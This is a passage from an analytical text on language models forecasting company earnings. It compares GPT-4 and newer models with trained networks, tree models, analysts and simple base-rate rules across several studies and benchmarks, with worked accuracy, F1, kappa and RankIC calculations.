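Kim and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with models trained on past accounts to make the same forecast. They reported that GPT-4 did as well as the best of these models, a small neural network, even though the network had learned from thousands of past cases and GPT-4 had no training on the task. This is arguably more surprising than the result for analysts, who have known biases that a statistical method can exploit.

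### The network and its scores

The network's inputs were 59 accounting ratios from Ou and Penman's list. Kim and colleagues left out the price-earnings ratio, since share prices do not appear in the accounts. The inputs pass through two hidden layers, with 256 and 64 units, to two output units, one for an increase in earnings and one for a decrease. The larger output is the forecast. Each hidden unit computes

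output = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ),

where the x's are the outputs of the previous layer, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b. A unit stays at zero until some combination of inputs crosses a threshold. This lets the network, like a decision tree, judge the same margin differently at Alder and at a grocer. It has about 32,000 adjustable numbers in all.

For each year, the researchers trained a new network on the previous five years' accounts and the earnings changes that followed them. To forecast from the 2000 accounts, for example, they used those of 1995 to 1999. They set aside a random fifth of this data to choose the settings and decide when to stop training. They trained a second network on the items in the balance sheet and income statement that GPT-4 received, dividing balance sheet items by total assets and income statement items by sales. They also compared GPT-4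 with a stepwise logistic regression like Ou and Penman's and a tree-based model similar to that of Chen and colleagues.

| Forecaster | Accuracy, % | F1 score, % |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, 59 ratios | 60.45 | 61.62 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | 60.31 | 63.45 |
| Neural network, items from the two statements | 60.12 | 61.30 |
| Tree-based model | 58.85 | not reported |
| Stepwise logistic regression | 52.94 | 57.23 |

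The first network leads GPT-4 by about 210 of the 150,678 cases, which is not a statistically significant difference. The paper's yearly figures contradict this, putting GPT-4 ahead in all 54 years by an average of 0.86 percentage points. It is unclear from the yearly table which of the two networks it covers, but the figures don't fit the second network either. That network trails GPT-4 by 0.19 points overall, and GPT-4's yearly lead was that small only in 1968, 2003 and 2011. Both sets of figures put the average gap below one point, so "about equal" is a fair description until someone recomputes them.

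The network also beat the analysts. In the three checks on companies with analyst forecasts, it scored between 59.98% and 61.11%, while the analysts scored about 53%. GPT-4 was slightly ahead of the network in one check and slightly behind in the other two. Whatever explains the analysts' low score, beating it did not require a large language model, since the network has 32,000 weights and no knowledge of language.

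### Always predicting an increase

Earnings rose in 55.5% of all cases, so a rule that always predicts an increase would be right equally often. Kim and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it follows from their base rate. The rule beats their logistic regression by more than two percentage points without using any accounting data. In the analyst sample, it beats analysts' first-month forecasts by 3.6 points and roughly ties with their forecasts from months four to six. GPT-4's accuracy on the full sample is 4.8 points higher than the rule's, which is a better measure of its skill than its ten-point lead over a coin toss.

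The rule does even better on the F1 score. It catches every increase, so its recall is 1, and its precision is the base rate of 0.555. This gives

F1 = 2 × 0.555 × 1 / (0.555 + 1) = 0.714,

or 71.4%, eight points above GPT-4. F1 gives no credit for correctly predicting a decrease, so a forecaster can raise it just by predicting increases more often. GPT-4's higher F1 score is therefore weak evidence that it is better than the network, although Kim and colleagues emphasize it. The lead may not even be real. The first network predicted an increase in 52.1% of cases, and this rate and its accuracy imply an F1 score of 63.2% instead of the published 61.62%. GPT-4's implied score is 63.4%, which agrees with the published one.

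The published rates are also enough to reconstruct how often GPT-4 was right about increases and decreases. In the earlier notation for accuracy (A) and the shares of predicted (p) and actual (a) increases, correctly predicted increases make up

(A + p + a − 1) / 2 = (0.603 + 0.530 + 0.555 − 1) / 2 = 0.344

of all cases. The other entries follow by subtraction.

| | Earnings rose | Earnings did not rise | Total |
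|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicted an increase | 34.4% | 18.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4 predicted a decrease | 21.1% | 25.9% | 47.0% |
| Total | 55.5% | 44.5% | 100% |

Earnings rose 65% of the time when GPT-4 predicted an increase and 45% of the time when it predicted a decrease. The forecasts are informative, but the predictions of a decrease were wrong almost half the time.

Cohen's kappa summarizes such a table in one number. It compares accuracy with the agreement e that one would expect from a forecaster who made the same number of each prediction at random:

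e = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = 0.503

κ = (A − e) / (1 − e) = (0.603 − 0.503) / (1 − 0.503) = 0.20.

Out of 1,000 companies, the random forecaster would be right about 503 times and GPT-4 about 603 times, so GPT-4 gets about a fifth of the way from guessing to perfect forecasts. The same calculation gives a kappa of 0.21 for the first network, 0.05 for the first-month analysts in their own sample, 0.04 for the logistic regression and exactly 0 for always predicting an increase.

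The base rate also helps explain why accuracy varied so much between years. In 1972, GPT-4's best year, its accuracy was 72.96% and its F1 score was 81.58%. These figures imply that correctly predicted increases made up about 60% of all cases and correctly predicted decreases only 13%. If GPT-4 predicted increases about as often as they happened, earnings rose in about 73% of cases that year, and always predicting an increase would have been about as accurate.

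### How strong the network was as an opponent

Kim and colleagues call their network state of the art, but they did only limited tuning. They tried three learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) of 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.1, and three dropout rates (the share of units that training switches off at random to prevent overfitting). They did not vary the number or size of the layers. The smallest learning rate would barely move the weights in the 50 passes through the data that the researchers allowed, and the largest often makes training unstable. The search may therefore have produced only three usable versions of one network, differing only in dropout rate.

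The inputs were also limited, but earlier work suggests that the choice of model mattered more. Chen and colleagues' random forest reached an AUC of 66.63% on 65 of Ou and Penman's variables. Kim and colleagues' second network got only 59.13%, close to the 57.96% Chen and colleagues got from a logistic regression on DuPont ratios. The two studies define an increase differently and cover different years and companies, so the comparison is only suggestive.

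The AUC of 59.13% is also strangely low given the network's other scores. Its accuracy and F1 score imply that it correctly predicted about 57% of increases and 64% of decreases. Those yes-or-no predictions alone would give an AUC of about 60.5%, the average of the two rates. Ranking companies by the network's probabilities should normally raise the AUC above that. Either the probabilities were a poor guide to which predictions to trust, or one of the published figures is wrong.

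The tree-based model's score is another reason for doubt. In Kim and colleagues' study, it was 1.6 points below the neural network's. But random forests and gradient boosting were among the best performers in the studies that Peng surveyed, and *V4FinBench* (2026), a test of bankruptcy prediction on over a million sets of annual accounts from Central Europe, found that gradient-boosted trees consistently beat neural networks of the same type. Kim and colleagues mention the tree model only in a footnote and don't give its settings, so it is hard to know whether trees suited their data badly or needed more tuning.

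A better model might not have scored much higher, since most of the change in annual earnings is unpredictable. Still, matching this network shows only that GPT-4 can do as well as a reasonable trained model, and the best trained model might do better.

### What GPT-4 adds to the network

GPT-4 and the neural network were about equally accurate overall, but the network's error rate rose more for companies that were small or had made a loss. On the full sample, Kim and colleagues estimated that a loss raised GPT-4's error rate by 13.4 percentage points and the network's by 18.1. A decrease in company size of one standard deviation raised the error rates by 3.4 and 5.5 points, respectively. The network must therefore have been more accurate than GPT-4 for large, profitable companies.

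Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4's general knowledge of business, but a simpler explanation may be extreme values in the network's inputs. A ratio can become enormous when its denominator is close to zero, as often happens at small or struggling companies. They describe standardizing the ratios but not limiting extreme values, which can distort a neural network's output. Trees would be less sensitive to these values because they only test whether a value is above or below a threshold.

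The best evidence that GPT-4 and the network complement each other is that the network's accuracy rose three points, to 63.16%, when it was given GPT-4's written analysis as well as the accounts. But a better-trained model might have extracted the same information from the accounts alone. The combined model's AUC was 65.90%, slightly lower than that of Chen and colleagues' random forest, which used only accounting variables but was, again, tested on a different task.

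Kim and colleagues did not test whether a second trained model would have helped as much. Combining two forecasters that make different errors often improves accuracy, so adding the tree model's forecast might also have raised the score. This matters because the language model in a combined system sometimes contributes nothing. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which accuracy stayed the same or improved when the language model was removed from several forecasting systems.

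Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4's and the network's forecasts in one regression to predict whether earnings rose. The coefficients were 0.170 for GPT-4's forecast and 0.053 for the network's, compared with 0.181 and 0.150 when each was used alone. GPT-4's forecast therefore seemed to contain most of the information in the network's, plus some that the network's lacked.

These numbers are hard to reconcile. By the equations given earlier for GPT-4 and the analysts, they imply that GPT-4's forecasts have more than twice the variance of the network's after adjusting for industry and year. Before that adjustment, the variances are nearly identical, because both predicted an increase in just over half of cases. Industry and year would therefore have to explain roughly 60% or more of the variation in the network's forecasts, which seems unlikely. GPT-4's joint coefficient of 0.170 and its t-statistic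 of 2.67 also appear in the regression with the first-month analysts, which covered a different and much smaller sample. A copying error could explain both problems.

An experiment outside finance shows more clearly when a language model should help. *Transformers Boost the Performance of Decision Trees on Tabular Data* (2025) combined Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosting. On a standard dataset about abalone, a shellfish, the language model scored 0.729 regardless of the number of training examples, while XGBoost improved with more examples.

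| Training examples | XGBoost | Llama-3-8B | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.647 | 0.729 | 0.671 |
| 25 | 0.697 | 0.729 | 0.742 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.729 | 0.764 |
| 1,336 | 0.847 | 0.729 | 0.847 |

The combination beat both of its parts at 25 and 50 examples, where the language model's general knowledge substituted for training data, but at 1,336 examples the language model added nothing. Kim and colleagues' network had about 14,000 company-years in an average five-year window, far more than XGBoost needed here. But earnings changes are much harder to predict from accounts, so a model needs more examples to learn useful patterns.

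### Newer language models against trained models

*EDINET-Bench* comes closest to repeating the comparison with a newer model. Its researchers, mostly at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, asked language models whether the profits of 451 Japanese companies would rise the following year. For comparison, they trained three small models on 549 companies from earlier years. Given the financial statements, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025 had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.53 for both XGBoost and a random forest and 0.51 for a logistic regression. Adding the text of the annual report raised GPT-5's AUC to 0.65 but did not help the trained models.

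Older language models did much worse. GPT-4o, from November 2024, had an AUC of 0.41 on the statements, so reversing its ranking would have given a better forecast. It may have done badly because it expected recent trends to continue when profits tended to bounce back. The benchmark also reports the Matthews correlation, which, like kappa, is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect forecasts. GPT-5 scored 0.20 on the statements, and GPT-4 Turbo also scores 0.20 when the correlation is calculated from the rates that Kim and colleagues published. The two tests used different companies, prompts and accounting rules, but there is no sign of a large improvement from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.

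GPT-5 won, but the trained models had only 549 examples to learn from, which is very few for such a weak pattern. They did better on the benchmark's other yes-or-no task, detecting accounting fraud, where they had 865 examples. A random forest reached an AUC of 0.75 on that task, higher than any language model.

Small trained models usually outperform LLMs when they have plenty of training data. In *Are Foundation Models Useful for Bankruptcy Prediction?*, Kostrzewa, Furman and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B the accounts of 20,000 companies from Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and asked it to identify the fewer than 1% that would end up in severe financial distress, meaning negative equity, negative operating profit before depreciation and a current ratio below 0.6. For distress one year ahead, Llama had an AUC of 0.914, or 0.932 with 20 solved examples in the prompt,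 compared with 0.968 for XGBoost. For distress four years ahead, XGBoost's AUC was about 0.11 higher than Llama's.

The language model's stated probabilities clustered at a few values, such as 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, which makes them unsuitable for pricing a loan. The model also took about an hour and a half to process the companies, while XGBoost took less than a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor. Kostrzewa and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models, such as GPT-5, might have done better.

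Training a language model on the task does not necessarily help. *V4FinBench*, which builds on the same data, trained the smaller Llama-3-8B and XGBoost on the same 16,000 sets of accounts, written out as text for Llama. In predicting distress one year ahead, Llama's AUC was 0.568, barely better than guessing, and XGBoost's was 0.937. XGBoost did this well even though only about 50 of the 16,000 companies were in distress.

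Boosted trees are no longer clearly the strongest baseline. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on tables instead of text, and it predicts new rows from labeled examples given as input. After further training, it matched or beat boosted trees on AUC at every horizon in *V4FinBench*. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found a similar result for loan defaults. The newest version, TabPFN-3, scored 0.764 without tuning, while CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, scored 0.750 after tuning. A fair test of a language model on financial statements should now include a model like TabPFN.

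Trirat, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MacroLens*, tested a wider range of tasks on 4,416 small US companies. They trained random forests and LightGBM, another gradient-boosting program, on up to 131 measures of share prices, accounts and the economy. The general-purpose language models were not trained on the tasks and received the information in a prompt. The simple rules in the table repeat the last share price or use what happened after similar past events.

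| Task and measure | Random forest | LightGBM | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share price over the next year, mean error, $ | 19.22 | 20.00 | 76.36 | 39.16 | 41.92 |
| Direction of the share price, % correct | 60.33 | 58.91 | 47.26 | 49.32 | – |
| Company's market value, median error, % | 50.78 | 52.35 | 73.22 | 88.17 | – |
| Market value without derived ratios, median error, % | 50.44 | 53.28 | 66.23 | 61.27 | – |
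| Return after an economic event, mean error, points | 24.15 | 23.64 | 21.03 | 20.86 | 21.29 |

A single case accounts for 99.6% of the total squared error in GPT-5.1's price forecasts, which makes them look worse than they generally were. Given 1,000 cases and a mean squared error of 3.71 million, the forecast for that share must have been off by about $60,000. That miss could contribute about $61 of the $76 mean error, leaving roughly $15 for all the other cases. The fourfold gap in the table is therefore misleading, but this does not show that GPT-5.1 beat the random forest, because the same share probably inflates the random forest's error too.

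GPT-5.1 also did poorly on the direction scores, which are not sensitive to outliers. The base rate may make the best models look better than they are. The random forest and three quite different neural networks all scored between 60.29% and 60.33%, as would be natural if about 60% of the outcomes went one way and all four models nearly always predicted that direction.

The valuation results are more reliable, because a few extreme errors do not affect a median and the trees were not trained on any of the 1,324 test companies. Still, the best model's typical error was half of the company's market value. All five general-purpose language models became more accurate when the researchers withheld eleven derived measures, such as profit margins and revenue growth, while the trees' accuracy hardly changed. Kim and colleagues had found that GPT-4 did better when it computed ratios itself, so supplying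 more ratios does not always help.

Tree-based models forecast returns less accurately than both the language models and the simple rule over the roughly two months after an economic event, such as a sharp rise in interest rates. The best language model's average error was less than half a point smaller than the simple rule's. When little is predictable, the main risk is finding patterns that aren't there, so a model that stays close to a simple guess will do relatively well.

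A language model can also be trained directly on market outcomes. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere, found that leading general-purpose models predicted gains far more often than they occurred and greatly underestimated the size of price moves. The researchers trained two smaller models on examples of how to investigate a stock, then rewarded them according to the returns that followed. Training raised the 30-billion-weight model's score on their benchmark from 27.4 to 54.7, above every general-purpose model they tested. In the full set of 412 cases from the most recent period, it scored 35.17, compared with 28.33 for a simple momentum rule, which predicts that recent price trends will continue. The 8-billion-weight model scored 25.91, below the momentum rule.

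## Forecasts of earnings per share against analysts, in past data and in advance

Kim and colleagues scored analysts only on whether they predicted the direction of the change in earnings, although analysts forecast an amount, such as $3.00 a share. When other researchers asked the same model for an amount, analysts were clearly more accurate.

### GPT-4 Turbo on earnings press releases

Analysts update their forecasts after reading the press releases in which companies announce their quarterly results. Li, Tu and Zhou (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same releases and asked it to forecast EPS. They picked 1,000 companies at random and used a two-year window centered on the model's knowledge cutoff, April 30, 2023, so that many of the results came out after the cutoff.

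The December 2024 version of the study covers 6,848 releases. For each release, GPT-4 received the text, two quarterly balance sheets and three quarterly income statements. Its instructions were to pick the three most useful sentences, work out the three most relevant ratios or trends, and then predict the direction and amount of the next quarter's EPS.

The researchers compared its forecasts with the consensus of analysts' GAAP forecasts and scored both against GAAP earnings. This avoids the mismatch between street and GAAP earnings in Kim and colleagues' study. They measured the error as

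error = |forecast EPS − actual EPS| / share price,

so an error of 0.01 means missing by $1 on a $100 share.

| Forecast | GPT-4 Turbo, mean error | Analysts, mean error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next quarter, whole period | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| One year ahead, before the cutoff | 0.071 | 0.038 | 0.033 |
| One year ahead, after the cutoff | 0.081 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

For the next quarter, GPT-4's mean error was 1.5 times the analysts'. The median errors were much smaller than the means, at 0.008 for GPT-4 and 0.004 for the analysts, so a few very large errors must account for much of both means.

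The year-ahead figures come from an October 2025 revision, which adds a fourth author, Shen, and covers 7,114 releases. The analysts' errors in those two rows are GPT-4's error minus the reported gap. After the cutoff, GPT-4's error rose by 0.010 and the analysts' by 0.005, which suggests that about half of the increase for GPT-4 came from those results being harder to forecast. The revision also repeats the test with GPT-4o, whose training data runs to October 2023, according to Dong and colleagues.

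In the next-quarter forecasts, GPT-4 trailed the analysts by 0.017 before the cutoff and 0.015 after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was widest, at 0.021, in the fourth quarter after the cutoff, when GPT-4 also reported more confidence in its forecasts.

GPT-4 was at a disadvantage in the next-quarter test because it saw only three quarters of income statements, which did not include the same quarter of the previous year. If a company earns half its annual profit in the three months before Christmas, its accounts for January to September would give little hint of that, but any analyst who follows the company would know it. Analysts also had a little more time, because the researchers used the first monthly consensus compiled after the company released its results. Analysts could have heard managers answer questions about those results by then. The study is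 therefore a fair test of whether GPT-4 could have replaced the consensus, but not of how well it reads accounts.

Li, Tu and Zhou also compared the ratios and trends GPT-4 chose with the measures other than EPS that analysts most often forecast for the same company. On average, 1.4 of the three measures matched. GPT-4 chose net profit margin for 79% of the releases, while analysts most often forecast earnings before interest and tax. In the 2025 revision, GPT-4's error was 16.8% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in agreement with the analysts' measures.

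The figure falls to 5.6% after controlling for company characteristics, and in the 2024 version the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for company size and the number of analysts. GPT-4 agreed with analysts more often, and came closer to their accuracy, at companies that many analysts follow, so the link may not mean that GPT-4 forecasts better when it works like an analyst. A better test would be to tell GPT-4 to use the analysts' measures and check whether its errors fall.

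### Right about the direction, wrong about the amount

Forecasts for Alder and two other invented companies show how far accuracy about direction and accuracy about amounts can diverge.

| Company | Last year's EPS | Model's forecast | Analysts' forecast | Actual EPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Kettles | $2.60 | $2.90 | $2.58 | $2.62 |
| Birch Toasters | $1.00 | $1.30 | $0.99 | $1.02 |
| Cedar Airlines | $4.00 | $3.50 | $1.20 | $1.00 |

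The model correctly predicts the direction of earnings at all three companies, while the analysts do so only at Cedar. But the model's average error is $1.02, compared with $0.09 for the analysts. At Alder and Birch, the analysts correctly expected almost no change and were unlucky to get its sign wrong. At Cedar, the model expected a mild decline, but profits collapsed. The analysts' forecasts would have been much more useful to an investor who owned all three stocks.

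Li, Tu and Zhou found that GPT-4 was worse than analysts at predicting the direction of earnings as well as the amount, so the two GPT-4 studies can't be reconciled by saying that the model is better at directions and analysts are better at amounts. GPT-4's EPS forecasts implied the correct direction in 49.3% of cases, and when the prompt asked for the direction explicitly, its answers were right in 47.7%. Analysts were right in 71.1%.

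The researchers point out that 49.3% is close to the 50.25% that Kim and colleagues reported for 2020, after a long decline in GPT-4's accuracy. That is weak support, since 2020 was the first year of the pandemic, which few could have anticipated from the 2019 accounts. The analysts' scores, 71% in one study and 53% in the other, are harder to reconcile. Quarterly earnings are easier to forecast than annual ones because less can happen in three months. Scoring analysts on GAAP forecasts also gives them credit for one-time charges they anticipated.

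A test of newer models on real data shows the gap between predicting the direction of earnings and predicting the amount. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) asked four models from the second half of 2026 to forecast the quarterly GAAP EPS of 50 large US companies. The models received each company's revenue, net income and EPS for the last four quarters, its EPS for the same quarter a year earlier, and its own commentary and guidance, all from before the quarter began. A forecast counted as close if it was within 5 cents or 10% of actual EPS, whichever was larger.

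The researchers also estimated when each model's financial knowledge ended by testing it on facts from successive months. The table below shows each model's scores on results that companies published after that point. The last two columns show how an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, did on the same questions.

| Model | Direction correct, % | Amount close, % | Older model, direction, % | Older model, amount, % |
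|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.0 | 32.3 | 64.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3 | 26.7 | 64.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.3 | 34.3 | 64.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 76.0 | 36.3 | 69.0 | 29.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was right about the direction four times out of five but close to the amount only one time in three. Direction seems to have been fairly easy to predict for these companies. For results published in mid-2025, before Sol's knowledge began to decline, the older model was right 87.7% of the time and Sol 88.0%. The test also left out quarters with very large one-time items, which are among the hardest to forecast. Sol's 80% score therefore does not show that it is better than the analysts who scored 71% on a random sample of companies.

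For the later results, Sol's average error was 0.30% of the share price, about 16% lower than the older model's 0.36%. Li, Wan and colleagues did not score analysts on the same quarters, so the test doesn't show whether newer models have caught up with them. The test also doesn't completely rule out hindsight. Sol's knowledge cutoff was about June 2026, so its earnings forecasts for April to June could have drawn on information about events in those months.

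In the same study, by Li, Wan and colleagues, Sol evidently did not use everything it could recall when it made forecasts. Given only a company's name and a past quarter, it recalled EPS to within the same tolerance in 87.3% of cases, but when it had to forecast the same quarters from the accounts, only 60.2% of its answers were that close. Poor forecasts are therefore not proof that a model has no memory of the outcomes. This weakens an argument by Li, Tu and Zhou, who reason that because GPT-4 trailed analysts even before its cutoff, it must have been processing the releases and not repeating results from its training data.

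### Forecasts made before the results came out

The cleanest way to rule out that a model is remembering the results is to collect its forecasts before the results exist. Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this in *FinDeepForecast* for ten weeks from October 27, 2025. Every Thursday they issued questions about companies in eight economies, with answers due by Sunday. Some questions were about a figure that a company was about to report, such as EPS or return on assets, and others were about whether an event would happen, such as a merger or a change of chief executive. They tested 13 AI systems, including "deep research" agents, which plan and carry out many web searches before answering.

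| System | Company figures close enough, % | Yes-or-no company events correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without web search | 6.8 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 22.8 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with web search | 20.7 | 79.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 26.2 | 81.4 |
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 26.7 | 80.6 |

The best system met the accuracy standard on about a quarter of the 723 company figures. The standard was strict, requiring forecasts to be within 5% for amounts in millions and within 1% for ratios and percentages. If a company's return on assets was 4%, the forecast had to fall between 3.96% and 4.04%, a range many good analysts would also miss.

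The scores on events look much better, but they may partly reflect the base rate. Web search more than tripled GPT-5's score on company figures. Some of that gain may come from analysts' forecasts, since a search for a company's upcoming results often turns up the consensus.

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) found that when 13 language models worked from company filings, their EPS forecasts also clustered near the analyst consensus. Even the strongest beat the median individual analyst only 40% to 43% of the time.

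Against that background, it is surprising that in November 2026 earnings forecasts from Samaya, a startup that sells financial AI to banks and hedge funds, were more accurate than the analyst consensus for 40 of 50 companies. *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026) describes the public test, which *Fortune* proposed after Samaya told the magazine that it could predict earnings better than analysts. *Fortune* and Samaya chose companies that were due to report third-quarter results between October 26 and November 5. Samaya submitted each forecast at least a day before the company's announcement, and *Fortune* compared it with the consensus from Bloomberg.

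Roberts gives the figures for some of them.

| Company and measure | Consensus | Samaya | Actual | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, revenue | $34.77 billion | $34.52 billion | $34.31 billion | Samaya |
| UPS, adjusted EPS | $1.62 | $1.65 | $1.67 | Samaya |
| Palantir, revenue | $2.18 billion | $2.30 billion | $2.31 billion | Samaya |
| Permian Resources, EPS | $0.625 | $0.69 | $0.69 | Samaya |
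| Yum Brands, EPS | $1.49 | $1.42 | $1.56 | Analysts |

If Samaya and the analysts had been equally likely to be closer each time, as in a series of coin flips, the chance of 40 or more wins would be

[C(50,40) + C(50,41) + … + C(50,50)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000012,

or about 1 in 84,000, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k companies out of 50. Luck of that kind is not a plausible explanation. But the calculation assumes that the 50 comparisons were independent, and they all came from two weeks of one earnings season. If consumer spending was stronger than analysts expected that quarter, they would have been too low for many companies at once, and a forecaster who noticed would have won all of those comparisons with a single insight.

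Even a small correlation between the outcomes makes 40 or more wins much more likely. If any two outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of wins is 1 + 49ρ times what it would be for independent coin flips. With ρ = 0.1, this is 5.9 times, and the chance of 40 or more wins rises from 1 in 84,000 to about 1 in 25. Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for this test, so 0.1 is only an illustration, but the true chance could easily be thousands of times higher than 1 in 84,000.

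The design also gave Samaya some room to choose favorable conditions. It helped pick the companies, and its chief executive, Maithra Raghu, said that analysts tended to win at very large companies that are the subject of a lot of private research. For each company, the test used either EPS or revenue, whichever was more important, so it mixed two quantities that are not equally hard to predict. It may also matter that Samaya approached the magazine, since a startup whose internal tests had gone badly would probably not have done so. There is no sign that Samaya manipulated the test, and repeating it with randomly chosen companies and one measure would address all these concerns.

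Timing could explain part of Samaya's advantage. The consensus includes forecasts that some analysts may not have updated for weeks, while Samaya could submit its forecast a day before a company's earnings announcement, after many of that company's competitors had reported. Samaya might therefore have beaten the published consensus without beating an analyst who made a new forecast on the same day.

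### Consensus plus the usual beat

*Fortune*'s test also lacked a simple rule for comparison. Since companies often beat the consensus, anyone can try to improve on it by adding a little. Suppose that the consensus for Alder is $3.00 and that the company usually beats it by 10 cents. The rule forecasts $3.10, which is closer than the consensus whenever actual EPS is above the midpoint of $3.05. In general, if C is the consensus and b the amount added, the rule wins whenever

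actual EPS > C + b/2.

The rule wins more often when the addition is smaller. A forecast of $3.001 for Alder will be closer than the analysts' almost every time Alder beats the consensus, even though it gives investors practically no new information. In a count of wins, which was *Fortune*'s headline measure, this forecast scores the same as one that predicts the exact result.

How well the rule does depends on how often companies beat the consensus. Roberts cites a 1997 *Fortune* article on seven of the most admired US companies, including Coca-Cola, Intel and Pfizer. Each had missed the consensus in fewer than five of the previous 20 quarters, so each had met or beaten it at least 80% of the time. These were unusually successful companies, and the figure includes quarters in which they matched the consensus exactly, when the rule would lose. The figure is therefore a rough guide to what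 is possible rather than an estimate for 2026.

Suppose, though, that each of the 50 companies had an 80% chance of beating the consensus. The rule that adds a tiny amount to the consensus would win 40 times on average, the same as Samaya's score, and would have a 58% chance of winning at least 40 times. Adding the full average beat would win less often, because it overshoots when a company beats the consensus by only a little. If the difference between actual and consensus EPS follows a bell curve, an 80% chance of a beat means that the average beat is 0.84 standard deviations. This rule then wins only when the beat is at least 0.42 standard deviations, which happens about 66% of the time. It would win 33 times out of 50 on average, with about a 1 in 40 chance of winning 40 or more.

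The published examples suggest that Samaya did more than add to the consensus. It went below the consensus for Verizon, correctly, and for Yum Brands, incorrectly. But in this small set it did no better than the rule of adding a tiny amount to the consensus. That rule would have been closer than the consensus for UPS, Palantir, Permian Resources and Yum Brands, and further away for Verizon. Both Samaya and the rule would also have been further away for Amazon and Google, whose revenue fell short of the consensus. Each was therefore closer than the consensus for four of the seven companies. A journalist picked these cases as worth describing, so they aren't representative of all 50.

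A version of the rule is likely to work, because it relies on the persistence in analysts' errors that Campbell and colleagues found. It would probably work less well for revenue, which companies have fewer ways to adjust than EPS. For a fair comparison, researchers would set each company's usual beat from earlier quarters before seeing the new results, and would compare the average size of the errors as well as the number of wins. Samaya's system would have to beat that rule, not just the consensus, to show that it had found something about these companies that their past results did not already show.

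*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) shows how much such a control can matter. In the study, language-model agents decided how to trade before 598 scheduled earnings announcements. Buying before every announcement, with no analysis, earned an average of 0.18% each time after costs, almost all of it in 2020. The agents mostly made the same bet, and none did better than the study's five simple controls after correction for the number of comparisons.

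## Company text and risk disclosures as predictors of returns and risk

A company's reports contain many more words than numbers. The US annual report (Form 10-K) discloses the company's risks in Item 1A. Both the annual and the quarterly report (Form 10-Q) include management's discussion and analysis (MD&A), in which managers explain the results. Managers also hold a conference call with analysts when they announce earnings. *Shapley in Context* (2026) argues that Item 1A is a good source for measuring risk because companies write it under regulatory requirements and can be sued over it. The threat of a lawsuit also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, so a long list does not necessarily mean that a company is in trouble.

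### From a paragraph to a number

Suppose Alder Kettles writes in Item 1A: "We buy all our steel from one supplier. The contract ends in March, and we have not agreed on new terms." Researchers have to turn this text into a number before they can test whether it predicts anything. Oh (2024), in *Discussion of Kim, Muhn, and Nikolaev (2024)*, calls this step the biggest hurdle in using language models in economics and describes three ways to do it.

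The simplest method is to ask the model for a score. A prompt might ask for a number from −1 (the stock will do much worse than the market) to 1 (much better), and the model might give Alder −0.4. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a variant in which the model answers 27 fixed questions about each annual report, each with a number from 0 to 100, and a linear regression uses the answers to rank the stocks.

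Another way is to turn the paragraph into an embedding and train a small model on the embeddings and outcomes of earlier years. This method doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what counts as bad news, but it needs a lot of past data, and it is hard to tell which words affected the prediction.

The third method is to have the model write a summary and then measure it. *Bloated Disclosures*, which Nikolaev later withdrew, measured tone. According to the abstract on the website of Muhn (2024), one of its authors, the summaries were often more than 70% shorter than the originals and more extreme in tone. One can also measure length. If the model writes 60 words about political risk after reading a 5,000-word call, the score is 60/5,000 = 0.012. Length is a crude measure of how serious a risk is, because a serious risk can be stated in a few words, such as "our only supplier has gone bankrupt."

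Once every company has a score, researchers can rank the stocks and compare the ranking with what happened afterward. Here are prompted scores for Alder and four other invented companies that file on the same day.

| Company | Score | Rank by score | Return minus the market's, % | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Foods | 0.3 | 1 | −0.5 | 4 |
| Cedar Airlines | 0.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Birch Toasters | 0.0 | 3 | 0.4 | 2 |
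| Dogwood Books | −0.2 | 4 | −1.0 | 5 |
| Alder Kettles | −0.4 | 5 | 0.1 | 3 |

When there are no ties, the rank information coefficient is

RankIC = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of stocks and d the difference between a stock's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 16, so RankIC = 1 − 96/120 = 0.2. The model was wrong about Elm and too gloomy about Alder, but 0.2 would still be an excellent average over many days.

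### Political, climate and AI risk in earnings calls

*From Transcripts to Insights*, by Kim and colleagues, is the best-known early study of risk. It used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, on 69,969 earnings calls that 4,983 companies held between January 2018 and March 2023. The model could handle only about 4,000 tokens at a time and the average call had 7,000, so the researchers split each call into parts. For political, climate and AI-related risk, they asked the model for a summary limited to what people said on the call and an assessment that could add its own judgment. They measured each risk by dividing the length of the summary or assessment by the length of the call.

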